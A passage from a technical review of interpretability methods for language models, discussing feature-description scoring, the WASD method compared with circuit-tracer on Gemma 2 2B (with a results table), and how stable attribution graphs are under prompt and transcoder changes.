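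*Circuit Insights* scores feature descriptions in two ways. Golimblevskaia and colleagues had a language model judge whether a description was clear enough to generate new text that activates the feature, and they measured whether the feature pushed the output in the direction the description implied. Adding information about circuits led to far fewer extremely unclear descriptions. It also made descriptions based on 24 million tokens competitive with ordinary ones based on 2.3 billion, though the larger dataset still gave the best results. All the methods did badly on the second measure. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, because a model rarely depends on a single feature, and suggest testing groups of features instead. Birardi and Paulo did so a year later.

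They tuned their pipeline's thresholds on a few pilot graphs and didn't test how much the groups change when the thresholds do. They compared the pipeline with random features and the most influential ones, but not with another grouping method. All their prompts ask for a fact that takes two steps to work out, so the four roles may not fit a refusal or a poem.

### Would another graph show the same circuit?

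A small change to the prompt, or a different set of transcoders, might produce a different circuit. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing the prompt while comparing *circuit-tracer* with its own method on Gemma 2 2B.

WASD looks for the smallest set of units that is enough to keep the model's answer the same. It ranks the units by *circuit-tracer*'s attribution scores, then fixes them at high values one at a time, keeping each one that makes the answer more stable when the prompt changes. It stops once the answer stays the same under at least 90% of the changes, then removes any unnecessary units. Yu and colleagues call the units neurons, but the units are presumably transcoder features, since their values come from *circuit-tracer*. For comparison, Yu and colleagues fixed the three, five or ten features that *circuit-tracer* ranked highest, at strengths tuned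 for the best results.

The prompts came from SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify a sentence as positive or negative, and CounterFact, which tests factual recall. The last column shows how much the selected set changed when a neutral phrase was added before the prompt, from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing in the original set remained).

| Method | Features fixed, SST-2 | Answer kept, SST-2 | Answer kept, CounterFact | Change in the set, SST-2 |
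|---|---|---|---|---|
| *circuit-tracer*, top 3 | 3 | 46% | 48% | 0.166 |
| *circuit-tracer*, top 5 | 5 | 41% | 49% | 0.190 |
| *circuit-tracer*, top 10 | 10 | 31% | 50% | 0.052 |
| WASD | 1.5 on average | 92% | 93% | 0.048 |

WASD is clearly better at keeping the answer the same, but its search only stops when it has reached 90%, so a result just above 90% is nearly guaranteed. The comparison also measures something graphs aren't meant to do. On the Dallas prompt, fixing "say Austin" at a high value would probably be enough to keep the answer, so a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set would drop "Texas" as unnecessary. The remaining set would control the model well but explain very little about how it got to "Austin". Still, the comparison is a useful warning to graph users that a feature's high rank in the graph doesn't mean it can keep the answer the same by itself. On SST-2,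 fixing ten top features even did worse than fixing three.

Adding a neutral phrase to the start of a prompt seems to leave most of the top features in *circuit-tracer*'s graphs in place, although Yu and colleagues call the graphs highly unstable under small changes to the prompt. The largest change they measured was 0.26, for the top ten features on CounterFact, which corresponds to replacing between one and two of the ten. On SST-2, the top ten were about as stable as WASD's set, with a difference well within the margin of error. The test covers only the highest-ranked features, so the rest of the graph, including its edges, could change more.

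Changing the transcoders probably matters more. In Jacopin's tests on Gemma 2 2B, the smaller public CLT had features for rhyme endings, while the larger had features for individual words. Steering at the line break controlled the next word about twice as often with the smaller CLT. Graphs built from the two CLTs would contain different nodes, and steering experiments on the same model would give different results.

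Some of this difference may disappear once an analyst groups the features. Several word features that promote words ending in "-out" could form one supernode, which would match the single "-out" feature in the smaller CLT. An analyst could check this for a particular circuit by retracing the prompt with other transcoders in the explorer. A step that appears in all the graphs, such as "Texas", is much more likely to be part of the model's computation than one that appears in only one graph.

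A stricter test would train two transcoders of the same size on the same data, but from different random starting weights, and compare the resulting graphs. Any difference could then come only from the transcoders' training. Graphs over neurons avoid this source of variation because a model has only one set of neurons. Two people who trace the same prompt through them with the same code and settings will get the same nodes and edges, although they may group them differently.
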